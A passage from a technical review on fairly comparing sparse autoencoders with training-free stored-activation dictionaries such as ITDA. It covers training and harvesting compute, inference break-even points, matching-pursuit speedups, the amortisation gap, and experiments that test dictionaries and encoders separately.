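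The compute used to find good settings should count toward the training budget if the next user would have to repeat the search. It need not count if the settings transfer to new models, because the search is then done only once. In either case, both methods should get similar tuning effort. The Gated SAE preprint lists 35 residual-stream runs of each design on Gemma-7B, which makes it less likely that the Gated SAEs did better because of extra tuning.

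Tuning changes the compute ratio because several runs can share one harvest of activations. Suppose a researcher tries six sparsity penalties for the SAE and six thresholds for the stored dictionary, using the same saved activations each time. The SAE would take 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs in total and the stored dictionary 2.4 × 10¹⁶, so the ratio would fall from about 200 to about 100. Harvesting again for each run would keep it at about 200.

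The full compute of failed fits should count toward the training budget, since users will have failed fits too. If one run in five fails, each usable dictionary takes on average 1.25 times the compute of a single run. Some failures, such as ICA's, also leave a smaller dictionary.

Public SAEs are already trained, so someone who only wants to use one needs to count only the download. Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope cover three popular model families, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* describes another set for Qwen3. On these models, a training-free method needs an advantage other than lower training compute. When no suitable SAE exists, the comparison should include the full training compute. The new Qwen3 set, for instance, covers only layers 0 to 8 of the 8B model. A claim that one method trains more efficiently than another should also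 include the full training compute, because dictionaries from either method can be published for download.

| Expense | When to count it |
|---|---|
| Harvesting | Always, divided among the dictionaries that share the activations |
| Search for settings | When a user would have to repeat it on a new model |
| Failed fits | Always, as an average per usable dictionary |
| Training a public SAE | In claims about efficiency, but not for someone who can download it |
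| Evaluation | Separately, with the same tests for each method |

### Recent savings in memory and harvesting

Old measurements can overstate the time and memory that SAE training now takes. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, by chanind-goodfire at the interpretability company Goodfire, reports savings from shorter number formats. With 262,144 atoms on Gemma 2 2B, two-byte weights and one-byte running averages cut memory from 49.6 to 22.5 gibibytes and the time per step from 0.179 to 0.127 seconds. Over 500 million activations, that reduces training from about 6.1 hours to 4.3, although the FLOP count stays the same. Recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them saved enough additional memory to run 200 training steps on one H100 GPU for an SAE with just over a million atoms.

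These savings can affect quality in ways that standard tests miss. Probing scores hardly changed with the one-byte averages, but reconstruction error was 23 times higher for the unusually large activations at the start of each sequence, which the training data had excluded. Rounding up or down at random during updates cut that error to about twice its normal level and made each step only 1.6% slower. In SAEs that learn a threshold for each atom, the one-byte averages also raised the number of active atoms from 17 to 70 with the same settings otherwise. The sparsity of an SAE baseline that uses these savings should therefore be measured after training, or the comparison may not be at equal $k$.

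Harvesting has become faster too. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* reports an overnight harvest from Kimi K2 Thinking at 14,000 activations per second on a machine with eight GPUs. Ten such machines could finish the job in six hours, compared with nearly a week for a simpler approach. At 14,000 activations per second, one machine could collect ITDA's 1.2 million activations in less than 90 seconds. Harvesting speeds up by the same factor for both methods, but this saves days for the SAE and less than an hour for ITDA. A comparison of elapsed times should use the same harvesting software for both.

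### Training the SAE at both budgets

The most useful comparison is with two SAEs, one trained at its usual compute budget and the other at the training-free method's budget. The first shows how much quality a user loses by choosing the training-free method. The second shows whether that method makes better use of limited compute, or whether SAE training just runs longer than the user needs.

For the stored dictionary in the example, the small-budget SAE would train on the same 1.2 million activations, with about 8 million presentations. It should use a brief warm-up and a learning rate retuned for the short run. The researcher should also try narrower SAEs, since extra atoms help little when data is scarce. With 1 million distinct activations, Koriagin and colleagues' SAEs explained 58.0% of the variance with 16,000 atoms, 58.7% with 32,000 and 58.6% with 64,000.

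The extra run takes about 0.5% of the usual run's compute, so ten attempts at tuning it would add only about 5%. If the stored dictionary wins at the small budget and loses at the usual one, training a few SAEs at budgets in between can show roughly where the ranking changes. If the SAE wins at both, low training compute is not a reason to choose the stored dictionary.

An SAE can also be trained on a small budget where full training is not possible. Leask and colleagues had already collected a million activations from Llama 3.1 70B for ITDA. An SAE with the same 17,939 atoms would need about 4.7 gigabytes for its weights, gradients and running averages, which fits on a consumer GPU. Training it for nearly seven passes over the saved activations would take no more arithmetic than the upper estimate for building the ITDA dictionary at $k$ = 40.

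## Comparing at equal inference cost

An SAE takes a lot of compute to train and very little to run. A dictionary of stored activations takes little compute to build, but matching pursuit has to search it for every activation. Which method uses less compute overall therefore depends on how many activations the researcher decomposes.

### The break-even number of tokens

Suppose both dictionaries have $m$ atoms of length $n$. The SAE takes $12mn$ FLOPs for each of its $T_{\text{SAE}}$ training tokens and $2mn$ for each of the $N$ tokens that the researcher later encodes. Plain matching pursuit takes $2kmn$ per token, both for the $T_{\text{ITDA}}$ tokens used to build the dictionary and for the $N$ tokens encoded later. The totals are equal when

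$$12mn\,T_{\text{SAE}} + 2mn\,N = 2kmn\,T_{\text{ITDA}} + 2kmn\,N.$$

Dividing by $mn$ and solving for $N$ gives

$$N = \frac{12\,T_{\text{SAE}} - 2k\,T_{\text{ITDA}}}{2k - 2}.$$

With $k$ = 40, an SAE trained on 500 million tokens and a stored dictionary built from 1.2 million use the same total compute once each has encoded about 76 million tokens. The stored dictionary uses less compute below that number, and the SAE uses less above it. At the break-even point, training accounts for about 98% of the SAE's total compute, while encoding accounts for about 98% of the stored dictionary's.

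Harvesting activations adds 2 × 10⁹ FLOPs for every token used to make either dictionary. The SAE needs about 499 million more of these tokens, which raises the break-even point to about 415 million tokens. Running Gemma on the $N$ later tokens takes the same compute for both methods, so it cancels.

Many interpretability projects use far fewer tokens than either figure. Leask and colleagues used 1.28 million tokens to find the passages that activate their Llama atoms. A search through a billion tokens would exceed both figures.

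The formula assumes that the dictionaries have equal width, that the search is plain matching pursuit, and that the stored dictionary has its full size throughout construction. The last assumption hardly matters. If the average search during construction covered only half the final dictionary, break-even would rise by less than 1%. Other changes have larger effects:

| Change to the example | Break-even |
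|---|---|
| None | 76 million tokens |
| $k$ = 20 | 157 million |
| $k$ = 80 | 37 million |
| SAE software skips zeros | 12 million |
| Stored dictionary has four times as many atoms | 18 million |
| Harvesting included | 415 million |
| Harvesting included, but the SAE replays 20 million activations | 88 million |

Leask and colleagues suggest that, because ITDA is quick to train, researchers could build much larger dictionaries to match an SAE's reconstruction. But searching a larger dictionary takes more compute for every token, so making the dictionary four times as wide cuts the break-even point to about a quarter of its previous value.

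The SAE uses less compute from the first token if a researcher can download a suitable one, or if it is trained on 8 million presentations, which takes the same arithmetic as building the stored dictionary. The break-even point does not measure quality. On Gemma 2 2B, a researcher below break-even would save compute by using ITDA but get worse reconstructions than from the available SAEs.

A researcher with a stored dictionary and many tokens to encode could train a one-pass encoder for that dictionary. Training with the atoms frozen takes about $10mn$ FLOPs per presentation, and the encoder saves $78mn$ FLOPs per encoded token. The savings would offset the compute for 50 million training presentations after about 6.4 million tokens, though the encoder would probably reconstruct less accurately than the search.

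### Storing the inner products between atoms

Plain matching pursuit wastes most of its arithmetic. After each pick, it compares the remainder with every atom from scratch, although the new matches follow from the old ones. If the search picks atom $j$ with weight $a$, the match with any other atom $i$ changes by a known amount:

$$\text{new match}_i = \text{old match}_i - a\,(d_i \cdot d_j).$$

The inner products $d_i \cdot d_j$ depend only on the dictionary, so software can compute them once and store them. In the earlier example with atoms A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8), the matches with the activation (3, 2) were 3, 2 and 3.4, so the search picked C. Since A · C is 0.6, the match with A becomes 3 − 3.4 × 0.6 = 0.96. Since B · C is 0.8, the match with B becomes 2 − 3.4 × 0.8 = −0.72. These are the same values as before, obtained without computing the remainder.

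The first set of matches still takes $2mn$ FLOPs, but each update takes only $2m$. At $m$ = 16,384 and $k$ = 40, this reduces the whole search from 3.02 billion FLOPs to 76.8 million, which is 1.7% more than the SAE's encoder uses. Orthogonal matching pursuit can use the same table, but it takes about a third more FLOPs than the SAE because it corrects for all the chosen atoms after every pick.

In exchange, the search needs more memory. The table has $m^2$ entries, or about 268 million, seven times as many as the dictionary. At four bytes each, they take up 1.07 gigabytes. Computing them takes about 1.2 × 10¹² FLOPs, and the faster search saves that much after about 420 activations. The table grows with the square of the width, so at 131,072 atoms it would have 17 billion entries and take up 69 gigabytes. The table is symmetric, so storing half of it is enough, but this makes looking up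 a row more complicated.

The table doesn't need to be in a published file, because anyone can rebuild it from the atoms. But it should count toward the memory needed to run the method, as HARP's search index does.

With the table, break-even in the example moves from 76 million tokens to about 177 billion, even without harvesting. Under the equal-inference rule, matching the SAE's encoding compute limits plain matching pursuit to about 410 atoms but allows about 16,100 for a search with stored inner products. A paper that matches inference FLOPs therefore needs to state which version of the search it counted and how much memory it used.

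### Measured speed and approximate search

Even at equal FLOPs, the search may be slower than the SAE. It makes its picks in sequence, and each update reads a row of 16,384 numbers from the table. Different activations usually need different rows, so a GPU can reuse much less data than it can in one large matrix product, and memory access may limit the speed.

Mendoza-Smith measured how much slower a search can be, using SAEs with 4,096 atoms and $k$ = 64 on Pythia-70M. The searches used orthogonal matching pursuit on one A10G GPU. Relative error is the length of the unexplained part of the activation divided by the length of the whole activation.

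| Dictionary | Encoder | Activations per second | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense SAE | Learned, one pass | 2,249,000 | 0.365 |
| Dense SAE | Search, one atom per round | 207 | 0.279 |
| Expander SAE, 7 nonzero values per atom | Learned, one pass | 1,799,000 | 0.570 |
| Same expander SAE | Search, 1 atom per round | 13,300 | 0.458 |
| Same expander SAE | Search, 4 atoms per round | 53,900 | 0.465 |
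| Same expander SAE | Search, 16 atoms per round | 215,000 | 0.489 |
| Same expander SAE | Search, all 64 atoms at once | 689,000 | 0.546 |

On the dense dictionary, the search was almost 11,000 times slower than the encoder, although it compares the remainder with every atom only 64 times, which suggests a ratio of about 64. At those speeds, a billion activations would take about seven minutes with the encoder and eight weeks with the search. A stored dictionary is also dense, so searching it could be similarly slow. However, this search recomputed the matches at every step. A full table of inner products for 4,096 atoms would take only 67 megabytes, so a much faster version is probably possible.

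Slow code also lowers the break-even point. Suppose an SAE takes eight hours to train and a stored dictionary takes eight minutes to build, as in Leask and colleagues' timings on GPT-2 Small. If the search handled 207 activations per second, processing about 6 million tokens would use up the time saved. This is only a rough estimate because the timings come from different models and machines.

Picking several atoms per round makes the search faster but approximate. On the expander SAE, picking four at a time ran four times as fast and kept about 94% of the reduction in error. Picking all 64 at once and then recalculating their weights kept only about 21%. Most of the improvement therefore came from choosing later atoms based on earlier ones, which a one-pass encoder cannot do.

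Gradient pursuit, another approximation, moves all the chosen weights a step in the direction that reduces the error instead of solving for the best weights exactly. Shabalin and colleagues used it for ITDA on the image model FLUX.1. A search index could also avoid comparing the remainder with every atom, at the risk of missing the best match. A comparison that uses any of these shortcuts should report error and speed measured at the same search settings.

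Matching pursuit can also save compute by using fewer steps for activations that are easy to reconstruct. An SAE compares the activation with all $m$ atoms whatever $k$ is, so lowering $k$ saves almost no compute.

### The amortisation gap

The amortisation gap is the difference between the weights a one-pass encoder produces and the best sparse weights for the same dictionary. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that this gap cannot be zero for an SAE with a linear encoder followed by a simple nonlinearity. The theorem applies when the dictionary is overcomplete, activations can combine at least two atoms, and a perfect method could recover the weights.

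To prove this, let $e_i$ be the encoder's direction for atom $d_i$. When only atom $i$ is present with weight 1, the encoder must return 1, so $e_i \cdot d_i = 1$. When atom $j$ is present too, the weight on atom $i$ must stay the same, so $e_i \cdot d_j = 0$. Each encoder direction must therefore be perpendicular to every atom except its own, which would require $m$ independent directions in a space with only $n$ dimensions.

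In the three-atom example, the encoder's direction for A would have to be perpendicular to both B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). In two dimensions, only the zero vector is perpendicular to both, and it cannot detect A.

The theorem is a worst-case result because it requires exact weights for every possible sparse combination. O'Neill and colleagues accept that an SAE might still be right for most combinations that occur in practice. The theorem also doesn't give the size of the gap or show that matching pursuit would do better on a given activation. In the example with (3, 2), matching pursuit missed the exact answer too.

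To see whether better encoders help on a language model, O'Neill and colleagues trained three methods on 406 million tokens from GPT-2 Small, each with 16,896 atoms:

- an SAE with the usual linear encoder and ReLU
- a multilayer encoder with one hidden layer of 8,448 units
- sparse coding, which found the weights for each batch with 100 gradient steps

For the interpretability scores, GPT-4o wrote and tested descriptions of 500 randomly selected atoms from each method. The F1 score combines the share of active examples that GPT-4o found with the share of its "active" predictions that were correct.

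| Method | Normalised error | Active atoms | Dead atoms | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear encoder | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | About 0.6 |
| Multilayer encoder | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Sparse coding | 0.070 | About 18.6 | None | About 0.6 |

The multilayer encoder reconstructed activations better with fewer active atoms. Its features also scored higher for interpretability, which is evidence against the worry that a more powerful encoder finds features that are harder to understand. But the comparison did not match inference compute. Based on the layer sizes, the multilayer encoder takes 11.5 times as many FLOPs per activation as the linear one. A linear SAE with more atoms would have been a useful control.

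The sparse-coding result is harder to use. Sparse coding had a higher error, but it also used about half as many atoms once O'Neill and colleagues treated weights below 0.00001 as zero. They say their implementation was not optimised for an experiment of this size and that poor training probably explains its low interpretability score.

The scores themselves also warrant caution. If active and inactive examples were equally common, answering "active" every time would give an F1 of 0.67, higher than the medians for the linear encoder and sparse coding. The paper reports a significance test statistic of 1,856, but that test cannot produce a value above 1,499 from 1,500 scores. Either the test used a different sample from the one described, or the figure is wrong.

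### Later evidence on better encoders

Mendoza-Smith confirmed that ordinary encoders can be improved. Searching the dense SAE's own dictionary cut its relative error by about 24%. But a method with lower error hasn't necessarily found the right concepts.

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial data with known concepts. They replaced the SAE's encoder with FISTA, an iterative method that repeatedly reduces the reconstruction error and sets small weights to zero. With the true dictionary, FISTA recovered the concepts almost perfectly. With the SAE's dictionary, it recovered them little better than the SAE's encoder did, because many of the learned atoms pointed in the wrong directions. FISTA can lower the error by finding better weights for those atoms, but it doesn't change the atoms themselves.

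They also learned a dictionary using FISTA as the encoder throughout. On eight classification datasets with Gemma 2 2B and 16,384 atoms, it averaged 95.8% accuracy, compared with 94.6% for a TopK SAE and 95.6% for a classifier on the raw activations. Both the atoms and the encoder differed from the SAE's, so we can't tell from these scores which of them caused the improvement over the SAE.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) tested a compromise between one pass and a full search. Its encoder revises its weights over five steps, using a learned matrix to correct for earlier choices. This matrix serves much the same purpose as the table of inner products and also has $m^2$ entries, so it saves arithmetic but uses more memory.

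On artificial data, the extra steps cut the reconstruction error from 0.318 to 0.001, and independently trained SAEs produced almost the same weights. On Pythia-160M, with 4,096 atoms and $k$ = 40, the benefits were much smaller. The error fell from 0.179 to 0.148, but probing accuracy was almost unchanged, at 90.7% and 90.8%. The decompositions also became less reproducible, with the overlap between the atoms that two independently trained SAEs used for the same activation falling from 53% to 38%. Nelson and colleagues suspect the cause is difficulty training the encoder, not a limit on what it can represent.

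*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* also reports mixed results from earlier work. It cites a study by Sun and colleagues on Pythia-160M in which iterative encoders changed targeted concepts more selectively. On Gemma 2 2B, however, SAEs with matching-pursuit encoders reconstructed better than one-pass SAEs but did worse on sparse probing and took much longer to train. In these studies, more inference compute reliably improves reconstruction, but it may not help users who want features for probing.

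### Testing the dictionary and the encoder separately

An ordinary comparison between an SAE and ITDA changes the atoms and the encoder at the same time. A two-by-two test adds the two missing combinations. The explained variances in this table are invented to show how to read the results:

| | Learned one-pass encoder | Matching pursuit |
|---|---|---|
| Learned atoms | 0.70 (ordinary SAE) | 0.76 (search on the SAE's decoder) |
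| Stored atoms | 0.63 (encoder trained for stored atoms) | 0.72 (ITDA) |

The learned atoms are better than ITDA's with either encoder, by 0.07 with one pass and by 0.04 with the search. The usual comparison puts ITDA ahead by 0.02 only because ITDA's encoder is better. If the learned atoms were better with one encoder and worse with the other, the right choice of dictionary would depend on the encoder.

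The two dictionaries in each column also have the same inference cost, because both have $m$ atoms and use the same encoding procedure, so neither has to shrink to 410 atoms.

In 2024, Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* proposed running a search on SAE decoders and used gradient pursuit. Mendoza-Smith later ran a two-by-two test of expander and dense SAEs on Llama 3.2 1B, matching the number of learned decoder values. The scores are cross-entropy loss scores.

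| Dictionary | Learned encoder | Orthogonal matching pursuit |
|---|---|---|
| Expander, 30 nonzero values per atom | 0.707 | 0.765 |
| Dense, 240 atoms | 0.767 | 0.772 |
| Expander, 102 nonzero values per atom | 0.758 | 0.798 |
| Dense, 816 atoms | 0.873 | 0.880 |

At the smaller size, the dense SAE's lead fell from 0.060 to 0.007 when both dictionaries used the search, so nearly all of it came from the encoder. At the larger size, the lead fell only from 0.115 to 0.082, so most of it came from the atoms. The main source of the lead differed between the two sizes, which is a good reason to run the test at more than one width.

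ITDA's published comparisons don't include all four combinations of atoms (stored or learned) and search method (gradient pursuit or a one-pass encoder). On FLUX.1, for example, Shabalin and colleagues compared stored atoms using gradient pursuit with learned atoms using a one-pass encoder, so ITDA's better reconstruction could come from its atoms or from its search. Running gradient pursuit on their existing SAE decoders would test this with little compute.

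Combining stored atoms with a learned encoder takes more work. A researcher would freeze the stored atoms as the decoder and train an encoder for them on the same data as the SAE, much as Korznikov and colleagues did with random atoms. The result would no longer be training-free, but it would serve as a control.

To avoid distorting the test, the researcher should rescale the SAE's atoms to length one and subtract the decoder's offset before searching. Both searches should use the same $k$ and the same rule on negative weights. A search can also select atoms that the SAE's encoder never activates, so the researcher should count the working atoms separately for each combination.

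Even then, each dictionary may suit the encoder it was made with. SAE training adapts the atoms to a one-pass encoder, while ITDA selects atoms for matching pursuit. Adding an MP-SAE to the comparison would help, because gradient descent fits its atoms to matching pursuit. At the same width and sparsity, an MP-SAE and ITDA have almost the same number of parameters, take up the same storage and use the same inference compute. They would still differ in training data and training compute, so the comparison would show what gradient training adds to the atoms at equal storage and inference compute.
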